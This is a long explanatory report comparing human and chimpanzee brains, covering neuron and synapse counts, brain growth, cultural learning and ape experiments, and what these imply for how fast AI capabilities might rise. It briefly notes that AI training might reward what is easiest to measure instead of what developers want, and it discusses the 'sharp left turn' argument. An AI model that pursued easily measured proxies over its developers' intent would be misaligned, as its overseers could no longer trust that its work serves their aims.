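A human neuron also has more connections than a rodent's. *Synaptic transmission in supragranular layers of the human cortex* uses computer models to estimate that a neuron in the upper layers of the human cortex has 20,000 to 30,000 excitatory synapses, compared with about 10,000 in rodents. *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying the Evolution of Connectivity in the Human Cortex* gives a similar ratio, three to four times the number in mice. Neither figure compares humans with chimpanzees. The closest evidence is that neurons in the prefrontal cortex have more spines, the tiny outgrowths on which most excitatory synapses sit, in humans than in other primates.

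The extra branches and spines on human neurons also look like a changed setting rather than a new algorithm, and this setting tends to change with brain size. In *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, Mahon (2024) notes that neuron branching and spine density increase in humans "as in most large-brained species", while cell types and circuits are remarkably similar across mammals. The neuron count therefore probably understates how much hardware humans gained. If each human neuron had 1.5 times as many synapses as a chimpanzee's, three times the neurons would mean 4.5 times the synapses, which are usually treated as the counterpart of an AI system's parameters.

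Human neurons have unusually low densities of ion channels, the pores that let charged atoms cross a cell's membrane and so produce its electrical signals. MIT News' *Study finds a striking difference between neurons of humans and other mammals* describes measurements on one type of cortical neuron in ten species, from a tiny shrew to humans. In the other nine species, larger neurons have more densely packed channels, which keeps the number of channels in a given volume of cortex constant. Human neurons have far fewer channels than this pattern predicts. *One Disorder, Two Brains* estimates that the channels' capacity to carry current is about a quarter of what the pattern predicts.

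Pumping ions back across the membrane takes energy, so a neuron with fewer channels uses less of it. The researchers think this saving may have let the human cortex grow past a limit on its size. But the closest relative of humans in the sample was the macaque, and the human tissue came from patients having brain surgery for epilepsy. Chimpanzees may have the same low channel density, in which case it cannot explain why humans differ from them. The researchers want to test species closer to humans.

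*Beyond scaling* (Werbos and Wack, 2026) gives this finding a central role. It divides mammalian brains into four levels, rodent, primate, human and cetacean (whales and dolphins), and argues that no lineage reached a higher level by adding more of the same. Each level has its own architecture for feedback, the signals by which a brain learns from the results of its actions. Rodents learn only from their own experience. Primates also learn by watching, thanks to mirror neurons, which fire both when an animal acts and when it sees another do the same. Humans, on this account, use less energy per neuron and more on long-distance communication, which let them act out past experience for others and eventually speak.

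The argument is weakest at the step from chimpanzee to human. It depends on the ion channel change having happened after the two lineages split, and no one has measured these channels in chimpanzees. Werbos and Wack also cite the large amount of white matter in the human brain, about 77% of the volume of its grey matter, as a sign that the saved energy went into long-distance wiring. But they also report that white matter grows as grey matter to the power of 1.23 across 59 mammals, and that the ratio approaches 80% in whales and elephants. The high human ratio is therefore mostly what we would expect in any large brain, and among primates, larger brains have sparser long-range connections, as noted above.

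Werbos and Wack have better evidence for the primate level, but it concerns a trait that monkeys already have, so the change came long before the split between chimpanzees and humans. In *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification*, Ventura-Antunes, Mota and Herculano-Houzel (2013) found that primates have less white matter than rodents with the same number of cortical neurons, and add it more slowly as neurons increase. The cetacean level relies partly on the count of 37 billion cortical neurons in the pilot whale, which the later count in a minke whale makes doubtful. Werbos and Wack decline to rank the intelligence of their four levels, so even if they are right about the architectures, we would not know how much ability each one added.

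### Genes and slower growth

*Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* estimates that the human cortex has about 8 billion more neurons than the cortex of other great apes. An embryo makes its cortical neurons in about 112 days, so a human embryo has to produce almost 3 million more per hour. Humans probably do this by having more progenitors, the dividing cells that give rise to neurons, and by producing neurons for longer. Because dividing cells double in number with each round, one extra round early on would be enough to double the final count. The cortex kept the same layers and the same proportions of cell types within them, so this is a clear case of evolution changing the number of neurons while keeping their basic organization.

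Human brains also mature slowly. *Isochronic development of cortical synapses in primates and mice* reports that, compared with rodents, humans and other primates produce brain cells for longer, reach full brain size later, learn to walk later and stay especially open to experience until a later age. A longer childhood gives a brain more data to learn from, which might matter a great deal even if how it learns stays the same. But the paper also reports that synapses develop on the same timetable in primates and mice, so not every part of development is delayed. Most of these comparisons are with rodents, so they cannot show how much of the delay is new in humans.

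Humans have a few genes that chimpanzees lack, the best known of which arose as partial copies of older genes. In experiments on animals, one of them, SRGAP2C, delays the maturing of synapses and increases their number, while another, ARHGAP11B, increases the supply of progenitors, the cells that produce neurons. The known effects of these new genes are therefore on amounts and timing.

Humans and chimpanzees can also share a gene that is active in only one of them. The website Newsmaven describes an October 2026 study by Patricia Gerdes and colleagues, who found that an old viral insertion switches off a gene called LINC00662 in chimpanzee cells. When they cut the insertion out, the gene became active again. Silencing the same gene in lab-grown clumps of human brain tissue reduced a marker of developing neurons but did not affect the tissue's overall growth. The change here occurred in the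 chimpanzee lineage, and nothing so far connects the gene to intelligence.

None of this evidence reveals a part of the human brain that chimpanzees lack. It is consistent with many small changes, some of which could well have improved the brain's algorithms. The main argument that some must have done so is based on the timing of human evolution.

### What the growth of the brain implies

Yudkowsky argued in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that most of the differences between humans and chimpanzees are almost certainly algorithmic. Evolution can change the size of an organ quickly when selection is strong. *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, had a brain about as large as a chimpanzee's. If enlarging that brain had been enough to produce a human, the change should have taken much less time than it did.

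A rough calculation supports the premise. Tripling a brain's size takes between 11 and 12 successive increases of 10%. Humans and chimpanzees split some 6 to 8 million years ago, or very roughly 300,000 generations, which leaves about 26,000 generations for each increase. Animal breeders can change the size of a body part by 10% in a handful of generations. So either selection for a larger brain was not strong and steady throughout that time, or something held brain growth back.

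One explanation for the delay is that better algorithms took time to evolve, and there was enough time for this to happen. Yudkowsky gives the standard formula for how long a helpful mutation takes to spread through a population, which is 2 ln(N)/s generations, where N is the population size and s is the mutation's advantage. A mutation with a 3% advantage would take 875 generations to spread through a population of 500,000. More than 300 such mutations could have spread one after another since the split, and many more could have spread at the same time. However, a mutation this helpful has only about a 6% chance of spreading at all, so each improvement might have had to arise many times.

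Yudkowsky also argues from the growth of hominid brains. By his figure, the human brain uses around 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work with 19%. If additional thinking were of little use, or if additional neurons added little to thinking, natural selection should favor saving the energy, and the brain should shrink. Hominid brains grew instead. Economists call a similar effect the Jevons paradox. When lighting becomes more efficient, people may buy so much more of it that they spend more on lighting in total. Yudkowsky concludes that improvements to the brain's algorithms must have increased the benefit of additional brain tissue.

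The reasoning establishes that the benefit of extra brain tissue rose relative to the burden of feeding it, which could have happened in three ways. Better algorithms could have made each neuron contribute more to ability. A new way of life could have made ability more valuable for survival. Food could also have become easier to get, as in the cooking hypothesis, which the primatologist Richard Wrangham proposed and Herculano-Houzel supports. We cannot determine how much each contributed from the growth of the brain alone.

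The tripling of the brain also doesn't show how ability depends on size, because it is consistent with different rates of return. Suppose that returns are logarithmic, so that ability is a × ln(n), where n is the number of neurons and a is the quality of the algorithms. Let v be how much a unit of ability helps survival and c how much each neuron hurts it. Evolution then favours the n that maximises v × a × ln(n) − c × n, which is n = va/c. For the brain to triple, va/c has to triple, which would take only a modest 44% increase in both v and a and a fall in c by a factor of 1.44. If ability instead grows with the square root of n, the best n is proportional to the square of va/c, so a 73% increase in va/c is enough.

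Both versions produce the same threefold growth, and in both, each additional neuron helps less than the one before. Yudkowsky accepts the general point, writing that the growth of hominid brains "tells us very little quantitatively" about what larger brains would achieve if their algorithms stayed the same. His one firm conclusion is that the path from *Australopithecus* to humans did not require a hundredfold increase in brain size. That rules out theories in which every noticeable gain in intelligence needs vastly more hardware, but not theories with more moderate diminishing returns.

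### Why not dinosaurs or elephants?

Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky returned to the question in an online chat in September 2021. Paul Christiano is an AI alignment researcher, and Ajeya Cotra was then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. Cotra had looked for a calculation of how quickly humans should have evolved if brain size were the main factor, but had found only general statements. She thought it very plausible that intelligence hadn't mattered much for survival. Weak selection for intelligence would explain why a change that was mainly brain growth took millions of years.

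Yudkowsky offered no such calculation but described how one would work. It would assume that larger brains bring steady gains in intelligence, that intelligence brings steady gains in survival, and that a brain's energy use grows in proportion to its size. If these assumptions explain why hominid brains grew, the brains of large dinosaurs should have grown even more readily, because the same increase in brain tissue would have used a smaller share of a dinosaur's energy. Growth should be easier still for elephants, whose brains already weigh three times as much as ours. Neither group became highly intelligent, so he inferred that hominids had better algorithms and therefore gained more from each added synapse.

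When Carl Shulman and Yudkowsky continued the chat a few hours later, Shulman gave some figures that can be used to check part of this. He pointed out that an elephant weighs about 40 times as much as a person, while energy use grows only as body mass to the power of two thirds or three quarters. An elephant therefore has about 12 to 16 times our energy budget. A cold-blooded dinosaur of the same weight would have had a tenth of the elephant's budget, although researchers disagree about whether dinosaurs were cold-blooded.

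| Animal | Energy budget, human = 1 | Share needed for a human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 1 | 20% |
| Elephant | 12 to 16 | 1.3 to 1.7% |
| Dinosaur of elephant weight, if cold-blooded | 1.2 to 1.6 | 13 to 17% |

Shulman weighed this lower burden against a lower benefit. Intelligence is less useful to an animal without hands, or to one that spends its day eating grass or filtering tiny prey from the sea. For a rough estimate of the difference, he looked at how strongly IQ correlates with success in different human jobs. The reported correlation is 0.6 or more for scientists and doctors but about 0.2 for simple manual work. If it were 0.1 or 0.05 for elephants and orcas, he reasoned, their benefit from intelligence would be four to ten times lower than ours.

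On these numbers, the dinosaur argument fails if dinosaurs were cold-blooded, because the benefit of a larger brain drops much more than its burden. The elephant argument is weaker but still holds. The benefit is four to ten times lower and the burden 12 to 16 times lower, so a larger brain would still have been somewhat more worthwhile for an elephant than for a hominid. But the elephant benefit figures are guesses, and success in a human job is a poor stand-in for the number of surviving offspring. The calculation mainly shows that the answer depends on how useful intelligence is to an elephant, which nobody has measured.

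Christiano made a different objection, that evolution does not reliably produce every brain an animal could support. Birds show that small, capable brains that need few resources are possible, yet most animals have not evolved them. Yudkowsky and Christiano each considered this a problem for the other's position. Christiano's argument seems stronger, since the dinosaur argument depends on evolution having found and followed any beneficial path that was open. But Christiano also granted that an explanation based on size takes "a modest predictive hit" because the largest animals are not much smarter.

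Shulman suggested a way to accept much of Yudkowsky's argument without new algorithms. He pointed to the densely packed neurons of birds and primates, which also let signals cross the brain faster. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that monkeys have three to five times as many cortical neurons as rodents or hoofed animals with a cortex of similar mass. Denser packing is a change in hardware, but it would raise the return on additional brain tissue just as a better algorithm would. Dense packing and the sparser wiring of primates are both much older than the split between humans and chimpanzees.

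### Where the two sides came closer

Christiano guessed that chimpanzees and humans differ mainly in brain size or neuron count. He argued that bird and primate brains had been growing faster and faster well before humans appeared, and that chimpanzees are already exceptionally clever animals. Whatever allowed brains to scale must therefore have been present before the chimpanzee lineage split off. Otherwise, the decisive innovation would have happened, by a strange coincidence, in a group that was already ahead for some other reason.

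Yudkowsky replied that fast-growing brains in clever animals are to be expected if cleverness depends on algorithms. Christiano agreed, provided that birds and chimpanzees already have the good algorithms. The acceleration is therefore no evidence either way on whether algorithms matter in general. It is evidence against the crucial algorithm having first appeared in the human lineage, but only if the pattern is real, and Christiano said he mostly knew about just birds and chimpanzees.

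Cotra pointed out that Yudkowsky had argued for an innovation between dinosaurs and humans but not yet for a major one between chimpanzees and humans. Yudkowsky replied that his model did not require one there "the same way". Because natural selection is a fairly smooth process, he expected 95% of what distinguishes hominids from dinosaurs to have existed already in the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees. He still believed that many genes affecting brain circuits had changed while hominid brains were growing, because he did not think more synapses alone would have helped so much. He held this view less firmly than his claim that there was an innovation between dinosaurs and humans.

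Christiano also made concessions. He was open to saying that by "size" he also meant the improvements in algorithms that normally accompany growth in primates, which he compared to the small corrections engineers have to make when they enlarge an artificial network. He accepted that human brains might contain one improvement comparable to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, as long as there had been about ten like it earlier in evolution. When Yudkowsky asked about 27 such improvements in the human lineage and 243 before it, Christiano first agreed and then said that 27 was implausible, and by then it was hard to tell what the two disagreed about.

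Christiano and Yudkowsky still disagreed about one piece of evidence. Christiano extrapolated from the relationship between brain size and test scores among people, and estimated that a chimpanzee should be about 4 SD below the human average, comparable to a person with an IQ of 40. He thought this was roughly right, apart from some human adaptations for culture, and it had made him take the size explanation more seriously. Yudkowsky thought the estimate was "pretty blatantly false". He objected that people with an IQ of 40 in our society mostly have damaged brains and are not scaled-down versions of other people.

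Christiano did not show how he reached the figure, but it is easy to reproduce. Suppose that one SD of human brain size is about 10%, and that each SD of size adds 0.35 SD of ability, the middle of Shulman's range for the correlation between the two. A chimpanzee's brain is 11.5 compounding steps of 10% below a human's, so the predicted gap in ability is 11.5 × 0.35, or about 4 SD. This calculation assumes that equal ratios of brain size bring equal gains in ability. If equal amounts of brain tissue bring equal gains instead, a chimpanzee's brain is only 6.7 SD below the human average, and the predicted gap in ability is 2.3 SD.

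The estimate therefore depends on the choice between logarithmic and additive returns, which it was supposed to help settle. It also assumes that size causes the whole correlation, and it extends a pattern observed among people to a brain far outside the human range. An IQ for a chimpanzee also has no clear meaning. The calculation is useful only as a check on whether size could be the main factor, and the result was not so absurdly small as to rule that out.

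Shulman, who had studied the brain evidence years before, thought it was compatible with size, experience and motivation explaining most of the difference between chimpanzees and humans, and he leaned towards that explanation. But he told Yudkowsky that he had once had the same worry about evolution and that the available explanations were "still not fully satisfying". Better evidence would have to come from the genes that changed during human evolution. Yudkowsky said he would like to find similar evidence, namely brain-related genes whose mutations researchers can date. A long series of changes to brain circuits, unrelated to size and spread over the period in which brains grew, would support his view. If the changes mainly affected the number of progenitor cells and the length of development, the case for size would become much stronger.

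It may not be possible to divide the credit for human intelligence cleanly between brain size and algorithms. Yudkowsky noted in a 2013 paper that a better algorithm makes additional hardware more valuable, and vice versa, which this report calls multiplicative scaling. Suppose ability is the product of size and algorithm quality, both of which start at 1, and that size triples while algorithm quality doubles. Ability then rises from 1 to 6, a gain of 5. Tripling size alone would have added 2, and doubling algorithm quality alone would have added 1. The remaining 2 come from the combination, so they cannot be credited to either change alone.

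### What would follow for AI

Cotra had started the discussion by asking Yudkowsky how his view of AI would change if the step from chimpanzee to human turned out to be mostly due to raw brain size. He answered that this would be "a pretty different world in a lot of ways". In his view, if hominids had just added more of the same and got predictable returns, intelligence would be less frightening and less dangerous by default. His expectation of sudden progress in AI therefore depends partly on a reading of evolution that he could not fully defend in the chat.

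Christiano expects AI to follow the pattern he sees in evolution and the history of technology. Large innovations come early, while the product is still poor, as with the Wright brothers' aeroplane, and are followed by a long period of scaling up and routine improvement. This progress can still be fast. In one scenario he described, the output of AI systems doubles every year until AI takes over the work of improving AI, after which the doublings take six months, then three, and so on. He also conceded that if AI systems improved themselves the way the game-playing program AlphaZero improved at Go, the change would be extremely fast.

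Shulman shared Christiano's view of how smoothly the technology improves, but he expected AI of roughly human ability to lead to an explosion in capabilities within a year. So someone can believe that human intelligence came mainly from scale and still expect a fast transition. The two sides differ more clearly on what should happen before the transition. Shulman said that he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if a single discovery with a much larger effect than the transformer's caused a sharp break in the trend on tasks such as programming or competition mathematics. Yudkowsky agreed that such breaks were more likely on his view, though he did not expect them within the next three years. He also counted the success of GPT-3, which OpenAI had made mainly by enlarging an earlier language model, as noticeable evidence for Christiano's view.

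Even if evolution did produce a decisive innovation, we could not infer from it when the equivalent would occur in AI. Cotra raised this point the next day, asking why the AI counterpart should lie in the future if the important change in evolution came somewhere between dinosaurs and the first clever birds or primates. The counterpart might have been the invention of neural networks, or the invention in the 1980s of the standard method for training them. In that case, AI would already have reached the stage where greater size brings greater ability, as primates had long before humans existed. Yudkowsky later answered other questions but did not answer this one.

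Yudkowsky's 2013 paper contains an argument about AI that works on either reading of the evidence. Since human and chimpanzee brains share nearly all of their structure, he compares human intelligence to the icing on a cake. Engineers who had built the cake would probably need less time to add the icing. He would be astonished if AI took eighty years to reach the level of *Homo erectus*, an extinct human species, and then another ninety to reach ours. The argument assumes that engineers build minds in roughly the order evolution did. Yudkowsky mentions chess programs as an exception, since they surpassed people at one task without having any of an early human's other abilities.

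## How much of the human lead over chimpanzees comes from culture?

A person alone in a forest could not smelt iron, however large or well designed their brain. People who smelt iron use knowledge that earlier generations worked out and passed on. Researchers use the term "cumulative culture" for knowledge that successive generations improve until it exceeds what any individual could invent. Some psychologists think most of the human lead over chimpanzees comes from cumulative culture. On this view, an individual human is only moderately better than a chimpanzee at solving a new problem alone, but far better at learning from others.

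In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) propose the cultural intelligence hypothesis, that young children have special social skills for absorbing what their group knows and that most other distinctively human abilities develop through these skills. They expect that a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few of those abilities. According to the rival general intelligence hypothesis, a larger brain makes humans better at everything, because they remember more, learn faster and plan further ahead.

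### Toddlers and apes take the same tests

The two hypotheses make different predictions about children too young for school. If humans simply have more general intelligence, these children should outperform apes by about as much on physical problems as on social ones. If the cultural hypothesis is right, they should be well ahead only on the social ones.

Herrmann and colleagues gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees with an average age of ten, and 32 orangutans with an average age of six. The apes lived in sanctuaries and a care centre. Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as following a hidden reward as its container moved, or reaching food with a stick. The other six were social, such as following a person's gaze, or watching someone solve a problem and then trying to solve it themselves. The table gives the percentage of correct responses.

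| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical, average** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **Social, average** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Understanding what others see or intend | 65 | 40 | 36 |

Children scored twice as high as chimpanzees on the social tasks. The two groups tied on the physical tasks overall, but chimpanzees were much better at using the stick (74% against 23%), while children were better at working out from a noise where a reward was hidden (85% against 61%). Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the children's strengths may have a common source in an understanding of unseen causes, including other people's thoughts. In that case, humans would have a more general advantage than the cultural hypothesis proposes.

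Nearly half of the social gap comes from a single social learning task with three trials. Without that task, the children would average about 69% and the chimpanzees 49%, a gap of 20 points instead of 38. The chimpanzees may have learned something from watching even though they scored only 10% on the task. Herrmann and colleagues later explained that apes often prefer to solve a problem in their own way, whereas children tend to copy the exact method. Exact copying preserves a technique even when the learner does not understand why it works.

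### Objections to the comparison

A human demonstrated the solutions to both the apes and the children. In *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes* (2008), De Waal, Boesch, Horner and colleagues argued that this handicapped the apes on exactly the tasks where they did badly. The children also had a parent beside them and heard spoken instructions. Herrmann and colleagues replied that the parents and the instructions should have affected the physical tasks as much as the social ones, so of these differences only the tester's species could explain the pattern. They had also measured how readily each participant approached unfamiliar people and objects. The children were shyer than the apes, and boldness did not predict social scores in any of the species. The only earlier study to compare human and ape demonstrators directly found no difference.

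The reply is fairly strong but not conclusive. Haun (2016) points out that no study had yet compared children and apes using both matching barriers and demonstrators of their own species. Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, raise the broader problem that such studies compare upbringings as well as species, because European children, unlike captive apes, have spent their lives among people who behave like the testers.

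Age is also a problem, because the children were toddlers and most of the chimpanzees were much older. A tie at two and a half might only mean that children, whose abilities are still rising, match chimpanzees at that age. Wobber et al. (2014), in *Differences in the Early Cognitive Development of Children and Great Apes*, compared 48 children with 49 chimpanzees and bonobos at the ages of two, three and four. At two, the children and apes did about equally well on physical tasks, but by four the children had moved ahead while the apes had stayed at the same level. On social tasks, the children led at two and had widened their lead by four.

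The cultural hypothesis predicts this order, with social skills first and other abilities following. But we would expect roughly the same order if a large brain simply takes longer to mature. A four-year-old has had two more years of both brain growth and teaching than a two-year-old, and no ethical experiment could separate their effects.

Later tests of other animals suggest that a tie on these tasks may mean little. In *The lemur baseline*, Fichtel, Dinter and Kappeler (2020) gave the tasks to three species of lemur. The smallest, the grey mouse lemur, has a brain of 1.6 cubic centimetres, about 1/230 the size of a chimpanzee's. It scored 64% on quantities, where chimpanzees had scored 68%. No mouse lemur solved the stick task, but on the other causality tasks mouse lemurs averaged 59% and chimpanzees 63%. Chimpanzees clearly led in tracking objects through space, by 71% to 51%. In *Ravens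 parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020) tested eight young ravens on an adapted version of the tasks and found that they did about as well as adult apes on everything except the spatial tasks.

If chimpanzees and mouse lemurs score about the same on several of the physical tasks, those tasks could easily miss a large difference between chimpanzees and humans. None of the lemurs solved the social learning task. The tests are therefore good evidence that children are unusually inclined to copy, but much weaker evidence that humans and chimpanzees are nearly equal at solving problems alone.

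### How much culture do apes have?

*Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars* (Kalan and Tennie, 2026) reports that researchers now largely agree that great apes have cultures, but still disagree about how those cultures differ from ours. One proposal is that apes never copy know-how. A young chimpanzee might learn from others where to look or what to eat, but would have to reinvent the technique for itself. If so, ape culture could never contain anything that a single ape could not invent, and it could not accumulate.

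*Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 66 chimpanzees in two groups at a Zambian sanctuary. The researchers gave each group a box that released food if a chimpanzee fetched a wooden ball, pulled out a drawer and held it open, put the ball in and pushed the drawer shut. For three months, with about 75 balls lying near each box, no chimpanzee managed it. The researchers then trained one female in each group. Fourteen others learned the sequence, and the order in which they learned it matched how often each had watched a successful chimpanzee.

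Chimpanzees can therefore learn from others what they failed to discover in three months, although many that watched often never learned. The ability may not require a large brain, since another study is titled *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*.

Evidence from the wild suggests that chimpanzees have also improved some techniques over generations. Gunasekaram, Battiston and colleagues (2024), in *Population connectivity shapes the distribution and complexity of chimpanzee cumulative culture*, compared genetic signs of past migration with the foraging habits of chimpanzees at 35 sites. In one complex habit, described in the University of Zurich's *"Genetic Time Machine" Reveals Complex Chimpanzee Cultures*, chimpanzees in the Congo region dig a tunnel to a termite nest with a strong stick, then fish for termites with a plant stem whose end they have chewed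 into a brush. Such toolsets were more strongly linked to past migration than simpler habits were, as we would expect if chimpanzees rarely invent toolsets and mostly get them from other groups. The researchers call this cumulative culture at an early stage.

Chimpanzee culture has stayed at an early stage for a long time. *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture* reports that chimpanzees have cracked nuts with stone hammers for more than 4,000 years. In roughly the same period, people went from bronze tools to spacecraft. Chimpanzees have the ingredients of cumulative culture, so the question is why theirs grew so little.

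### How better copying feeds on itself

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, gives part of a possible answer in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill passes through ten people on average before someone gets it wrong. Raising that chance to 95% halves the error rate and doubles the average to twenty people.

The same arithmetic applies to everything a group knows. Suppose a group invents one new skill per generation and passes on a fixed share *p* of the skills it already has. Its stock levels off at 1/(1 − *p*) skills. Raising *p* from 50% to 55% increases the stock only from 2 to 2.2, but raising it from 90% to 95% increases it from 10 to 20. At 99%, the group can maintain 100 skills. The same improvement in copying therefore adds far more skills when a group already copies well.

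Suppose that old skills also help people invent new ones, as fire does with metalworking, and that every 50 known skills lead to one extra invention per generation. If the group passes on 97% of its skills, it loses three in every hundred and gains two extra ones, and its stock levels off at 100. If it passes on 98.5%, the gains exceed the losses and the stock never levels off. Starting from 100 skills, the group would have about 290 after 100 generations, or 2,500 years, and about 44,000 after 1,000 generations, or 25,000 years. For the first few thousand years, the 1.5-percentage-point improvement in copying might have seemed unimportant.

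These numbers are invented, and the real process was surely less abrupt. Some skills are much easier to copy than others, so a species would cross the threshold for catching fish long before the one for building boats. Contact between groups also matters, because a group that loses a skill can relearn it from its neighbours. Gunasekaram and colleagues propose that more movement between groups in the human lineage started an irreversible dependence on cultural exchange, while limited contact held chimpanzees back.

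Richer culture could also have favoured larger brains. When there is more worth learning, the ability to learn it helps survival more. In the simple model of the previous section, with logarithmic returns, doubling the survival value of each unit of ability doubles the brain size that evolution favours. Larger brains might then allow more accurate copying, which would enrich culture further. Cooking, a skill people learn from others, would have made those brains easier to feed. Brains and culture would then scale multiplicatively.

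The timing only partly fits the idea that social skills drove the growth of the human brain. Herrmann and colleagues suspect that the crucial skills had not yet evolved in *Homo erectus* one to two million years ago, because its brain grew during childhood much as a chimpanzee's does and its groups left few signs of distinct cultures. But *Homo erectus* already had a brain roughly twice the size of a chimpanzee's. If they are right about the date, something else must have driven that earlier growth.

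Culture more easily explains the later history. The oldest known fossils of *Homo sapiens* are about 300,000 years old, while farming began about 12,000 years ago. People with brains about as large as ours therefore spent some 96% of the species' existence as foragers, mostly with tools of stone, wood and bone. With fire, clothing and almost certainly language, they were already far ahead of chimpanzees. But brain size explains little of the difference between their achievements and ours.

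As with brain size and algorithms, we cannot cleanly divide the credit for the human lead between brains and culture, because a human without any culture would achieve very little, and so would a chimpanzee with access to human knowledge.

### What does this imply about a jump in AI?

Vinding, in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, objects to the argument that AI will be as far ahead of us as we are of chimpanzees. He thinks the comparison credits the individual brain with what networks of brains built over thousands of years. Early humans probably had about the same potential to learn physics as we do, but had nobody to learn it from. If a somewhat better brain did not produce modern science by itself, we should not expect a comparable improvement in one machine to let it suddenly surpass everyone else.

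Vinding adds that symbolic language and cumulative technology were "zero-to-one" steps, which can happen only once. This argument is less convincing. The evidence on chimpanzee toolsets suggests that technology grew from a small base rather than from zero. Also, nobody before the invention of writing could have known how large a step it would be, so our failure to think of another such step is poor evidence that none exists.

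Christiano leaned towards brain size in the dispute over size and algorithms, but he has a separate reason to expect the usefulness of AI to rise fairly steadily, which would hold even if the human jump was sudden. Evolution favoured whatever helped chimpanzees survive and reproduce, which had little to do with inventing technology or passing on knowledge. A fairly simple change might therefore have made chimpanzees much better at both, but there was little selection pressure for it. Even among humans, knowledge mainly benefits the group, while natural selection acts mostly on individuals, who gain little from teaching the next generation. AI developers, by contrast, select for usefulness all along, so Christiano doesn't expect a long period in which AI systems resemble chimpanzees and accomplish almost nothing.

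Ngo asks why no other species underwent the change if it was simple. Parrots, for example, can pronounce words but have no language. He considers three explanations and gives a rough probability that each is the most important.

| Why other species lack advanced culture | Ngo's probability | What it would suggest about AI |
|---|---|---|
| It is of little use without near-human general and social skills | 40% | Usefulness may jump once the other skills are in place |
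| It would be useful, but evolution does not select for it directly | 45% | The human jump says little about AI, as Christiano argues |
| It is too complex to evolve without those skills | 15% | New abilities may come quickly once the other skills exist |

The second explanation has some support, because language requires both a speaker and a listener, and the listener has to worry about lies. But animals have evolved other forms of cooperation despite similar problems, often starting among relatives, so Ngo doubts that this obstacle is a sufficient explanation.

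Ngo also doubts that AI developers will avoid evolution's oversights. Researchers neglected neural networks for years after an influential book criticised them in 1969. Training might also reward whatever is easiest to measure instead of what developers want. Ngo gives a 50% chance that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at culture, and a 30% chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement to AI. If Christiano's argument needed both and they were independent, it would have only a 15% chance of holding. Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast change, because these considerations are speculative and a small part of the question.

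Christiano's argument may not need such a strong version of the second condition, though. Researchers can miss good ideas for years and still judge each system by how useful it is, whereas evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness. Missed ideas would cause large jumps mainly if they had become much more powerful by the time somebody found them. Ngo points out that this depends on how ideas combine with computation. If computation can substitute for ideas, its steady growth smooths out progress. If each makes the other more valuable, an idea found late, when computers are much faster, produces a larger jump. He was unsure which was true but thought AI had been moving towards the second case.

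### AI starts with the library

Early humans had to build up their culture and the ability to learn from it together, because neither was much use without the other. Developers train language models from the start on an enormous written record, so any improvement in how the models learn from it helps immediately. If human achievement started slowly and accelerated late because people had to build that record, AI has already passed the equivalent step. But once models have absorbed most of what people have written, they will need new knowledge from somewhere else to keep improving.

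The step could still recur in another form. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope rejects the argument that, because human civilisation advanced much faster than evolution, AI will suddenly gain abilities much faster than its training provides them. One reason to doubt the parallel is that genes pass on almost nothing a person learns, so culture gave humans a way to pass on knowledge that had barely existed before, whereas developers can already copy everything a model has learned.

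But a system that keeps learning while it works, and shares the results with all its copies, would still have an advantage that no human society has had. A person needs years to pass on a skill, and the learner may get it wrong, while a computer can copy a file exactly in seconds. In the simple model above, with perfect copying, the stock of skills would grow by about 2% per generation, doubling every 35 generations. That would take about 875 years for people, but about three years for AI systems that pooled their learning once a month.

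The 2% is as arbitrary as before, and perfect copying would spread mistakes as well as discoveries. Copies of one model might also keep finding the same things. The rate of growth would then depend on how often AI systems discover something both new and correct and how quickly they or people can check it, neither of which we can learn from chimpanzees.

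## Why do people differ so much in ability when their brains differ so little in size?

Chimpanzees and humans differ in brain size, wiring and culture, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes to the gap in ability. People differ less from one another, because they all have the same kind of brain, and the largest healthy brains have less than twice the volume of the smallest. Yet some people do original work in mathematics while others find it hard to add fractions. In 2022 Beren Millidge pointed out that this is puzzling if minds follow scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate an artificial network's performance to its size or training data.

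Artificial networks show roughly logarithmic returns to size and data. On a logarithmic scale, a brain with 20% more neurons is only 8% of the way to having ten times as many, so if ten times the neurons brought a clear improvement, the improvement from 20% more should be barely noticeable. Millidge thought comparisons between species fit this pattern, since animals seem to need many more neurons to become noticeably cleverer. However, the differences in ability between people do not seem to fit it.

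He considered four explanations. A tiny improvement in how well a brain works might let its owner solve many more problems. The differences between people might be small and only look large to other people. People might carry different numbers of harmful mutations, which make some brains work worse than others of the same size. Or some people might have a better brain architecture. The more brain size matters, the less these explanations have to account for. Researchers have studied the effect of size in both famous brains and large samples of ordinary ones.

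### Einstein's brain

The pathologist Thomas Harvey removed Albert Einstein's brain within hours of his death in 1955 and weighed it at 1,230 grams. *The exceptional brain of Albert Einstein* (Witelson, Kigar and Harvey, 1999) compared it with the brains of 35 men whose average IQ was 116. Those brains averaged 1,400 grams with a standard deviation of 118 grams, so Einstein's was about 1.4 standard deviations below their average. Age explains part of the difference. Einstein died at 76, and in an earlier study, the average weight between the ages of 70 and 80 was 1,342 grams.

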